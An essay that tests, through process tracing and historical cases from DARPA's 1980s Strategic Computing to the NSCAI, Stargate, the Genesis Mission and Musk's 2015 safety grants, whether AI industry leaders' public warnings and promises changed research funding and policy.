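# How public AI narratives from industry leaders have steered research funding and regulation

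## What would show that a public claim by an industry leader changed policy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. A few companies build the most capable systems. The people who found, run and finance these companies often talk about the technology in public, as their predecessors in the computing industry did in the 1980s. They have promised cures and economic growth, and warned that AI could end human life, that China will get ahead, and that many office workers will lose their jobs. Governments, research funders and the companies themselves have spent money and written rules on these subjects, often soon after a prominent statement.

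In May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that AI needed stricter government oversight. Senator John Kennedy asked him to "tell us what rules to implement", according to Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*. The request suggests that Altman was gaining influence over policy, but people who study such moments disagree about what they show. Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, argues that stories about AI are "central drivers" of law and policy across borders. A sceptic could reply that officials do what they already intended to do, or what events force them to do. A more cynical sceptic could say that the talk is cover for regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

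This disagreement matters because, if speeches steer policy, a few people with money at stake can change the law by giving interviews. If they don't, old drafts and lobbying registers would be better sources for understanding AI law.

### Leaders, narratives and what they claim

Here, "industry leader" means a founder, chief executive or major investor of a company that builds or sells AI or its hardware, when speaking in public. Academics, campaigners and officials are excluded even when they make the same claim. Some people are hard to classify, such as Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. Anyone who traces the influence of the commission's report has to ask whether it came from the report's status as a government document or from Schmidt's standing in the industry.

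A narrative is a repeated public account of what AI is, where it is heading and what should therefore be done. Boine uses the word more broadly, for public metaphors and experts' mental models, because both limit which policies seem reasonable. The narrower sense makes testing easier because one can look for a recommendation in a law.

Lobbying, unlike a public claim, is private and aims to change specific text, as when a company's staff ask a legislator's staff to change a definition in a bill. A company can lobby against the same regulation it supports in public. The Oxford Political Review essay accuses technology companies of asking Congress for regulation while fighting it through lobbyists and in the courts. If the resulting law follows the lobbyists' text and ignores the chief executive's speech, the speech had little effect on the law.

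A narrative also differs from a technical finding, though it often grows out of one. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improve predictably, as a power law, with the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the computation used in training. Other laboratories can test this finding. Many people went on to adopt the narrative that more scale would eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people at every cognitive task, and that regulators should therefore monitor how much computation a developer uses. Boine describes this narrative as a worldview that AI developers came to share with the safety researchers who monitored them.

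Most of what industry leaders say about policy falls under four types of claim. One is the promise that AI will solve some large problem if governments fund it or leave it alone. A clear example is the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023, which claims that more technology can solve any material problem. Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* argues that a promise needs an urgent, widely acknowledged problem and a credible promiser, and that promisers gain credibility by presenting technical progress as a kind of natural law. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) adds that promises about AGI last unusually long because their payoff lies in a future too vague for anyone to show that they have failed. The paper is theoretical and relies on statements by AGI's promoters, so it explains how attention could last but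 does not measure whether it did.

A claim of danger is a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects (existential risk). It is used to support safety research, licences and limits on development. A law that reflects this warning is hard to attribute to a chief executive, because philosophers and non-profit institutes give the same warning and may have influenced the law instead. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), for example, uses a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, to represent the warning.

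Claims about a foreign race say that a rival country will win unless the government spends more or regulates less. Joly describes the same appeal in European technology policy, where fear of lagging behind creates the urgency. The Oxford Political Review essay recounts that the heads of two defence suppliers, Scale AI and Palantir, told a US House subcommittee about the threat from China's AI while their companies were selling AI to the military. The remaining type of claim is a forecast of job loss, which implies a need for retraining, new taxes or income support. A warning that a product will replace staff also advertises the product to employers.

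### Three effects a claim can have

"Influence" covers several effects that leave different evidence. An attention effect occurs when a claim puts a subject on the agenda of a government, funder or company. In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker's chief executive warns of a shortage of AI engineers, and a parliamentary committee that had never discussed the subject holds a hearing on it.

A claim has a design effect when it supplies the content of a measure, such as a licence, an audit or a threshold. For example, a founder might propose in a speech that a safety auditor approve every large model, and the ministry's next bill might include that requirement.

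A justification effect occurs when officials cite a claim to justify a decision that they had already made, or would have made, for other reasons. For example, a science minister might settle the budget for a supercomputer in the spring, then quote an investor's forecast at the opening in the autumn.

A claim can have one of these effects or several at once. The supercomputer example matters most for method because the minister names the speaker, praises the forecast and spends the money, which looks to an outsider like success for the investor.

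### Why expect speeches to matter at all

Sociologists of technology have studied promises since the early 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. *Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993) centrally claims that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the process. Someone describes a possible world in vague terms, others derive from it specific functions the technology would have to perform, and those functions justify a protected space with its own project and funding. The cycle then repeats, sometimes with a smaller gap between the promise and the work. Nerlich (2017) quotes a later article by van Lente and colleagues on how expectations attract allies and help in "building mutually binding obligations", so a funder who has accepted a promise cannot easily drop it. Borup and Konrad also describe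 cycles in which expectations rise and then collapse. If this is right, leaders' promises should affect research budgets more than statutes, and the money should be at risk once the promise disappoints. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, hold that people use the future to marshal resources in the present, but they insist on distinguishing representations of the future from their actual effects.

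Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies at Harvard, introduced the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries with Sang-Hyun Kim in 2009, at first for nations. In 2015 she redefined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted in Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025, *Shaping the future*) and extended the idea to companies and social movements. Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* explains that such visions help governments justify new investment in science. According to the same programme's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision becomes an imaginary only if other people adopt it and start working to make it real. It follows that a leader's speech should spread most widely where it fits a future the state already wants, which is also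 where its separate contribution is hardest to see. Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the idea to AI and find that warnings of extinction, calls for acceleration and criticism of present harms each narrow the range of policies under discussion. They read one text for each position, so their evidence concerns the texts' possible effects on policy rather than their actual effects.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a more mechanical account in 1984, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Problems compete for officials' attention, proposals circulate among specialists inside and outside government, and political conditions change independently of both. Occasionally a policy window opens, often briefly, and someone can bring the three together. Kingdon called the people who invest time, energy and money in doing this policy entrepreneurs,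 and an industry leader who makes public claims is an obvious candidate. The idea comes from a 1972 model of how organisations choose, whose inventors, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recalls, wrote of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". A proposal may therefore be years old when a speech makes it timely. DeLeo and colleagues also report a long-standing complaint that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. Such loosely defined terms can fit almost any episode after the fact, so the account is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

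### Process tracing

According to the theories, public claims can change policy. Nobody can rerun history without a particular speech to see whether it did, so political scientists use process tracing. They test a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method partly through a Sherlock Holmes story.

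The easiest test is whether the claim came before the policy. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme, and Boine builds much of her case on the episode. But the book in which Lee told the story came out in 2018, so it could not have influenced the Chinese plan, even if the matches did. It could only have affected later decisions, for instance in Washington.

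Comparison with a case where the claim was absent, or where officials ignored it, can help show whether the policy would have happened anyway. Boine herself notes that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, and that Canada was first, in March 2017, without having suffered a comparable defeat at a national game. A Chinese plan was therefore likely even without AlphaGo, though the matches may have affected its date or ambition, as Lee believes.

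Reuse of wording or design is more direct evidence, if the wording is distinctive. A leaked White House presentation recommended a 5G network without China, to keep Beijing from "grabbing the commanding heights of the information domain". Boine thinks the phrase came straight from the Chinese plan. That is possible, but "commanding heights" has been a stock phrase since Lenin used it to describe state industry in 1922, so two writers could easily use it independently. An odd number, an unusual definition or a copied mistake would be much stronger evidence.

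Records of access can show that industry leaders had an opportunity to influence policy. According to the Oxford Political Review essay, 13 of the 22 people reported to have attended Senator Chuck Schumer's closed-door meeting on AI rules in September 2023 were technology chief executives. A year later the White House discussed AI infrastructure with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, but with nobody from universities or civil society. These records don't show whether any influence came from public claims or private lobbying, which only minutes, e-mails or interviews can establish. Interviews also need to be read with caution, because chief executives have reason to exaggerate their influence and officials have reason to deny it.

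This evidence should be weighed against rival explanations, and each should be tested in the same way. If commercial interest explains a measure, the measure should favour the speaker's company and match what its lobbyists asked for. If an event explains it, similar governments should have reacted to the event even where no leader spoke. If officials already wanted it, their files should contain plans older than the claim. Earlier scandals, for example, can explain the original list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act without any industry leader's influence. Boine observes that the list resembles a catalogue of scandals from the preceding years, such as a recruitment tool at Amazon that penalised women and a Dutch fraud-detection system that wrongly accused thousands of families.

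Collier sorts tests of evidence by whether passing them is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation. Passing a hoop test is necessary. If the auditor in the bill came from the founder's speech, the speech must predate the first draft that includes an auditor. A later speech would rule out the explanation, but an earlier one would only leave it possible. Passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient but not necessary. A drafter's note crediting the speech would nearly settle the matter, but its absence proves little because drafters rarely write such notes. Passing a straw-in-the-wind test, such as finding a name on a guest list, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Passing a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, which Collier concedes is hard to achieve in social science. He also warns against treating the categories rigidly.

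### A worked example

Probabilities can express degrees between those categories. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, treat a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information. They have reworked Fairfield's earlier research on taxing economic elites using this approach instead of Collier-style tests. Bayes's theorem is the rule for updating these beliefs. The new probability of each explanation is its previous probability times the probability of the new evidence if that explanation were true, divided by the total of these products for all the explanations so that the results add up to 1.

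Suppose a founder calls in a speech for an auditor of large AI models, and a bill on AI follows some months later. Before reading the bill, an analyst puts the probability that the speech shaped it at 0.3 (all numbers here are invented). The analyst then finds that the bill repeats the proposal, and judges the chance of this to be 0.6 if the speech shaped the bill and 0.2 if it did not, since other people had thought of auditors too. Since 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, the probability that the speech shaped the bill rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56.

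Then an archivist finds a draft of the bill that predates the speech and already includes the auditor. The probability of such a find is 0.5 if the speech did not shape the bill. If it did, the probability is 0.1 rather than zero, because the founder may have prompted changes to an existing text. The estimated probability that the speech shaped the bill therefore falls to about 0.20.

| Evidence | Probability if the speech shaped the bill | Probability if it did not | Estimate afterwards |
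|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.30 |
| The bill repeats the proposal | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| A draft older than the speech turns up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Only the ratio in each row matters. The resemblance is three-to-one evidence that the speech changed policy, and the old draft is five-to-one evidence against it, so together they leave the analyst more doubtful than at the start. The analyst must estimate the figures for the draft with the resemblance already known, to avoid counting the same information twice.

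An e-mail in which the drafter credits the speech would be a smoking gun, so finding one would change the estimate much more than failing to find one. If the chance of finding such an e-mail is 0.2 when the speech mattered and 0.01 when it did not, finding one raises the estimate from 0.20 to about 0.84, while searching and finding nothing lowers it only to about 0.17.

The old draft is evidence against the claim that the speech shaped the bill's design, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that the speech drew attention to the bill. Legislators may have ignored the bill until the speech made auditors a topic of active debate, as Kingdon's account would lead us to expect. Estimating the effect on attention requires a separate calculation with other evidence, such as the dates when hearings and staff assignments began.

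### What the method cannot settle

The inputs are judgements, and honest people will choose different ones. An analyst who started at 0.6 instead of 0.3 and agreed about everything else would end at about 0.47. With explicit numbers, the two analysts can see where they disagree, but not who is right. More evidence usually narrows the gap, but in politics much of the evidence is in unrecorded conversations.

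The arithmetic also assumes that exactly one of the listed explanations is true, but a speech and a lobbying campaign can both contribute to a bill, and the same commercial interest can motivate both. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) defend the probabilistic method against this and other doubts in *Understanding Bayesianism*. An analyst can list "speech alone", "lobbying alone" and "both" as separate explanations, but then has to say what evidence would distinguish "both" from the other two, and often little would.

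Slow effects are even harder to show. If ten years of talk about a race with China have changed what officials regard as common sense, no draft or e-mail will record the change, and "what officials already wanted" will look like an independent cause even though the talk partly produced it. The method doesn't specify how far back to look, so whoever uses it must choose. Survey experiments can test whether a leader's statement moves opinion on average, but not whether it produced a given law.

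Evidence that a claim influenced policy does not show whether the claim was true or the speaker sincere, because a correct warning and a self-serving one can reach the same committee through the same channels and leave the same documents.

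## Have warnings of a foreign race brought public money to AI research?

Industry leaders who warn of a foreign race ask for more public money or less regulation. Requests for money are easier to check, because a legislature has to vote on the amount. American politicians have heard the warning on a large scale twice, about Japan in the early 1980s and about China since 2017.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

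In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, then transistors, then increasingly dense chips. The new machines were meant to draw inferences from stored knowledge, using many processors at once and a style of programming that treats a computation as a logical proof. Although the United States led Japan in nearly every branch of computing, the plan was hard to dismiss because Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in cars and consumer electronics and were gaining in memory chips.

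The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They thought the United States was two to three years ahead but "squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day", as quoted that August in The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*. They wanted a national laboratory for knowledge technology. Feigenbaum was also an industry leader who had helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two companies in the business of expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to problems such as medical diagnosis). He took the warning to a House committee, where he called reasoning machines "the manifest destiny of computing" and recommended that the country turn to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA had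 long funded his research.

Three large programmes began in 1983. Britain started the Alvey programme in June, with a budget of £350 million over five years. In September a consortium of American companies, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), began operating, and its members invested $300 million over the next eight years. In December Congress approved DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion over a decade on top of the agency's existing computer research. The timing alone does not show that the book prompted these programmes.

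### What DARPA had already planned

Robert Kahn, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, took over DARPA's computing office in 1979. DARPA's funding had shrunk in the early 1970s and had not recovered, so he accepted the job on condition that the office's budget would grow. By 1982 that budget was $82 million a year. Kahn believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were about to advance quickly, and in the autumn of 1981 he proposed a major initiative to Robert Cooper, DARPA's new director. Japan was unveiling its programme at the same time, which Roland and Shiman treat as a coincidence.

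Money was available for other reasons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter proposed raising the 1982 defence budget by $26.4 billion, and President Reagan soon asked for another $32.6 billion. Cooper, who was also an assistant secretary of defence, helped plan the build-up and defend it in Congress.

In a September 1982 draft of the plan, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan. By May 1983 he had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union, while the three main fields of research stayed the same, which suggests that fear of one particular rival had not determined the research. The final version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), dated 28 October, opens with "critical problems in defense" and recent technical advances.

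The book cannot have been the origin of the programme, because Kahn's first proposal predates it. It could still have helped in Congress, which voted later. Roland and Shiman think that the argument about Japan did more than any other to sell the programme there, and they trace much of the alarm to Feigenbaum and McCorduck. The dates give some reason to doubt that the book was so influential. In April 1983, months before the August reviews, Anthony Battista of the House Armed Services Committee's staff was already telling Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Battista recommended giving the programme substantially more than the $50 million that Cooper had requested for its first year. Feigenbaum may have been spreading his message before publication, but Battista's own example was the car industry, which he could have known about without a book on AI.

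Cooper and Kahn did not share the alarm. They visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had made the trip specifically to collect material for the argument. He may have exaggerated his own cunning, but his account is close to conclusive evidence of a justification effect. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, did worry about the Japanese programme, however, and Roland and Shiman list Japan among Kahn's own reasons for wanting more money, after his faith in computers and his sense that the technology was ready.

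Feigenbaum and McCorduck's proposal had little influence on the design of DARPA's program. DARPA gave contracts to universities and companies rather than building the national laboratory they had proposed. Cooper insisted on military applications that Congress could picture, so the final plan promised a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Commercial interest better explains who benefited, since Teknowledge and IntelliCorp both won contracts. But Cooper wanted competitive bidding, and other start-ups won contracts too.

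John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a draft of *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (JMC, 1983) that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their governments, in language that suggested a battle to the death. The project then consisted of about 40 engineers on loan from Japanese companies. When McCarthy visited, he was told that no one there was working on common sense, his own research subject.

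### Britain and the companies

Britain also reacted to the Japanese announcement, though its government had never heard from Feigenbaum, as would be expected if the announcement alone was enough to release public money. A delegation from its Department of Industry went to Japan in October 1981, and a committee under John Alvey, head of research at British Telecom, reported in 1982. On 28 April 1983, ministers told Parliament that they would support a programme on the scale the committee had proposed, provided that industry paid half the cost of its own projects (Hansard, 1983). The government's share came to £200 million, of which it had allocated £133 million to 192 projects by July 1985 (Hansard, 1985).

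*To every thing there is a season* (Policy@Manchester, 2018), by an evaluator who followed Britain's Alvey programme for seven years, describes it as a response to Japan. Domestic politics mattered too. According to Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, quarrels between departments and hostility between academic and industrial researchers had held Britain back until the 1982 report broke the deadlock. Keliher's *Policy-making in information technology* (1987) set out to explain why Margaret Thatcher's ministers, who preached withdrawal from the market, put money into one of its fastest-growing sectors. A foreign challenge would have given them an excuse to spend it.

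In the case of MCC, an academic alarmed the industry leaders. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote to the presidents of computer companies after learning of the Japanese plan. Partly in response, William Norris, chairman of Control Data Corporation, gathered eighteen industry leaders in Florida early in 1982, and they agreed to form the consortium. The companies funded it themselves, and Congress helped in 1984 by reducing the damages that such joint ventures risked under antitrust law.

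### When the machines did not arrive

Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence it had promised. Two members of a Defense Science Board panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, had doubted from the start that AI was ready, but they recorded their dissent in a December 1984 report, a year after Congress had approved the money. A deficit-reduction law disrupted the programme's budget in 1985. Jacob Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI projects sharply. The agency kept the parts that worked, chiefly parallel computing, and continued under the name "high performance computing", with a list of "grand challenges" replacing the goal of thinking machines.

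DARPA's experience only partly supports the sociologists' prediction that unmet promises put funding at risk. AI researchers lost funds, but computing as a whole kept its budget under a new name. Some participants cared little about the later results. According to Roland and Shiman, one told a conference in 1985, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money."

Japan's project ended in the early 1990s as a commercial failure, so the danger that had justified the spending never arrived. Alvey ended without a successor of its size. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley, its former director, concedes an "apparently less than optimal impact" but credits the programme with bringing universities and companies together and training skilled people.

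### The $32 billion figure

The race with China has involved much larger sums. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, paraphrasing the Chinese government's plan from that July, told a Washington conference that China would catch up by 2020, move ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. A defence bill created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the following year, and Schmidt went on to chair it. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all had people on the commission, while privacy and civil rights groups had none, according to ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*.

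The commission's final report, in March 2021, called for civil research spending on a scale new to AI. NSCAI's *Winning the Technology Competition* proposes doubling federal funding for non-defence AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion a year in fiscal 2026. The starting point was about $1 billion, according to Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn*, and five doublings bring that to $32 billion. The figure therefore came from a growth rate rather than from adding up the costs of specific projects. It also went well beyond the National AI Initiative Act, which had become law only two months earlier, according to Peterson (2021). The Trump administration had already proposed the first doubling of civil AI research in February 2020, to be reached by 2022.

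The commission had more success with recommendations that cost little or already had sponsors. Before the final report came out, Congress had put several of the commission's early proposals into the latest defence policy bill, Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* reported. They included a Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology. The same bill authorised subsidies for American chip factories, which the commission supported and Congress funded in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

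The commission also wanted a National Technology Foundation, a new agency to turn science into engineering. In the 2022 act, Congress instead gave the existing National Science Foundation (NSF) a technology directorate. Senator Chuck Schumer had proposed such a directorate in a $100 billion bill in 2020, before the commission's final report, so the idea may not have come from the commission, though the directorate looks like a weaker version of the agency it wanted. A Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, another main recommendation in HSToday's summary, was never created.

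The $32 billion reappeared in May 2024, in a policy roadmap from the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Schumer, then majority leader, and the group's three other senators had held nine forums on AI with more than 150 experts, and Schmidt attended the first. The roadmap called for "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible, but press accounts differ on whether the sum was annual or a total. Washington Technology's *Senate AI roadmap calls for $32 billion for AI programs* (2024) presented it as emergency funding and quoted Schumer as saying that it was "not all in the first year". The senators suggested emergency appropriations to close the gap between current spending and the $32 billion level. Schumer was reusing a method that had worked in 2022, when, as AIP pointed out, he helped to obtain emergency money for chips.

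The senators credited the commission for the figure but changed what the money was for. The commission had meant it for research and development, while the senators wrote "innovation" and included among their priorities grants to local election offices, new computers for the bureau that enforces export controls, and overdue repairs to the buildings of the government's standards institute. They also asked Congress to pay for parts of the 2022 act that it had authorised but not fully funded. An authorisation only permits spending, and an agency receives nothing until Congress also passes an appropriation.

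Congress passed no emergency appropriation. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Congress funded most of fiscal 2025 by extending the previous year's budgets. The government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research that year, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, roughly a fifth of the $16 billion that the commission's schedule required. If the 2021 and 2025 figures count the same things, spending more than tripled in four years. That is fast growth for a research budget, but some of it would have happened anyway.

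### A Manhattan Project for AI

By 2024 some people in the industry wanted more from government than research grants. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was setting up an investment firm, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that AI laboratories had such poor security that China could catch up by stealing their secrets, and that the US government would end up running a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared this project to the Manhattan Project.

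In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the comparison in its top annual recommendation, asking Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also asked for multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. That request is consistent with commercial interest having shaped the proposal, and one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir. The essay came out five months earlier and may have had some influence, but the shared phrase is weak evidence of this because people had been calling for Manhattan Projects on all kinds of subjects, including AI, for years. Congress has not created the programme. Schmidt himself opposed the idea in March 2025, when he and two co-authors argued that a race for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke China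 into sabotage.

The largest sum in this account was to come from private investors, with no government appropriation. On 21 January 2025 President Trump stood beside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a company that intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The partners promised to secure American leadership in AI. Builders were already at work on the first site, in Texas, and Trump offered help with permits and electricity. The announcement is evidence that the partners had access to the president and his approval, but it does not count as government support for research.

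The government's own project came ten months later. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which uses the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. The order described a race for technological dominance and invoked the Manhattan Project, but the plan itself was older. The department's national laboratories had published plans for AI in science in 2020 and 2023, and in July 2024 the department proposed an initiative called FASST, with a similar combination of laboratory data, very large computers and scientific AI models. Congress had also already given the department $150 million, in July 2025, to prepare scientific data and build models with industry. The order also has little to do with acquiring AGI. The mission's director, Darío Gil, wants AI to double the productivity of science within a decade.

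Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 Genesis projects by July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The count reached 297 in October, when the Department of Energy announced new awards at the end of the first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The announcements that day included $159 million in second-phase awards, according to Graham (2026) in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. Officials now describe the work with the AI companies' word, "superintelligence", though they are funding research in energy, basic science and national security.

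Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported in late November that both chambers of Congress had refused the $1.2 billion requested for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow at most $467.8 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices. Gil told her, "We are limited by funding."

| Item | Sum | Source of money | Status by late November 2026 |
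|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt commission's target for civil AI research | $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026 | Public | Congress never appropriated it |
| Federal civil AI research, fiscal 2025 | About $3.3 billion | Public | Actual investment |
| Stargate | $500 billion over four years | Private | Announced target |
| Agencies' contributions to Genesis | Over $5 billion | Public | Commitments by about 15 agencies |
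| Companies' contributions to Genesis | $2.5 billion, including computing and access to models | Private | Commitments, largely in kind |
| Energy Department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Public | Both chambers refused |
| Genesis work in the Senate draft, fiscal 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Public | No final vote yet |

Much of the $5 billion is probably money that would have gone to research under another name, because agencies can commit only what Congress has given them, and Congress has not yet passed the Genesis budget for 2027. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Gil rejects reports that the department is diverting funds from the rest of its science programme. In the 1980s, by contrast, DARPA obtained $1 billion on top of its existing computing budget, which made it easy to win researchers' support because nobody had to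 lose a grant to pay for the programme.

### Events and hawks

Events in China might explain part of the American response without Schmidt or Aschenbrenner. AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017 and the Chinese plan of 2017 came before the commission, and Schmidt's speech drew directly on the plan. The plan alone might have led Congress to create some kind of commission. But it does not explain the $32 billion figure, which the commissioners calculated themselves and which has no counterpart in Chinese documents.

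A cleaner test came on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to cost much less. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call. Commentators again made the comparison with Sputnik. After the Soviet satellite's launch in 1957, the US government created NASA and the agency that became DARPA, and Congress paid to train a new generation of scientists. After DeepSeek, the White House proposed in its next budget request to cut the NSF's funding by more than half, though it tried to protect AI research within the smaller total. The shock cannot explain Stargate either, since the partners had planned it long before and announced it before the markets reacted. It may have made Genesis easier to justify, but the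 department's plans were older.

Washington's existing hawkishness explains more. Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, became deputy secretary of defence in 2014 and was using that post to promote a strategy of offsetting Chinese and Russian advances with AI and autonomous weapons before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. The officials who created the commission were therefore asking for advice from people who largely agreed with them. Yet hawks who wanted to beat China had cheaper options than funding civil research, such as restricting chip exports, and they used them.

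Private investment probably also weakened the case for public money. It exceeded $109 billion in the United States in 2024, about 33 times what the government put into civil AI research the following year. CSIS argues that public and private funding complement each other, because companies underinvest in early-stage work whose benefits they cannot capture. But a legislator who believed the warnings of a race could still conclude from the investment figures that the country was already paying to win it. That conclusion was harder to reach in 1983. When Cooper toured the computer industry to promote Kahn's plan, he found companies unenthusiastic about it, although many were forming their own research ventures.

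### Verdicts

The warning about Japan served mainly as justification. DARPA already had its plan and a rising defence budget when Feigenbaum and McCorduck published their book. Cooper did not believe in the threat but used it to win votes. The book may have added to the attention Congress was already paying, but it did not shape the plan's design. In Britain, the Japanese announcement put the subject on the agenda without their help.

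Schmidt's commission, which warned of competition with China, drew attention to AI spending. The Senate working group copied its funding proposal, including the dollar figure, but Congress did not fund it. Most of the commission's measures that became law already had sponsors. The call for a Manhattan Project gave Genesis some of its language and helped justify plans that the Energy Department had already drawn up. Stargate brought the largest funding pledge, but all of the money was private.

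## Have warnings of danger brought money to safety research and changed what the labs do?

Feigenbaum and Schmidt needed legislators to act on their warnings. Industry leaders who warn that AI itself is dangerous can also appeal to philanthropists, who may fund safety research, and to AI companies, which can change their practices without a law. Their influence should also be easier to trace, since funders publish many of their grants and a lawsuit among OpenAI's founders has made their early emails public.

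### Musk's $10 million

Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, began warning the public about AI in 2014. In August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine much smarter than themselves, or to correct a mistake in its goals. In October Musk likened AI to "summoning the demon", according to socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015).

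The following January Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new Boston non-profit whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. FLI had just held a conference in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, this agreement among researchers moved Musk to give, and he offered the same reason in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). But he had warned about AI before the letter came out and, as CSER (2015) pointed out, was already advising Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The researchers probably gave him a way to fund work on a concern he already had.

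Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 won grants worth about $7 million in all. Three projects worked on methods for AI systems to learn what people want by watching them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University studied how systems could explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich, president of the main American AI society, studied how they could act cautiously in situations their designers had not foreseen. Other grants funded work in economics and law, and $136,000 went to a study of human control over weapons, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended a year earlier.

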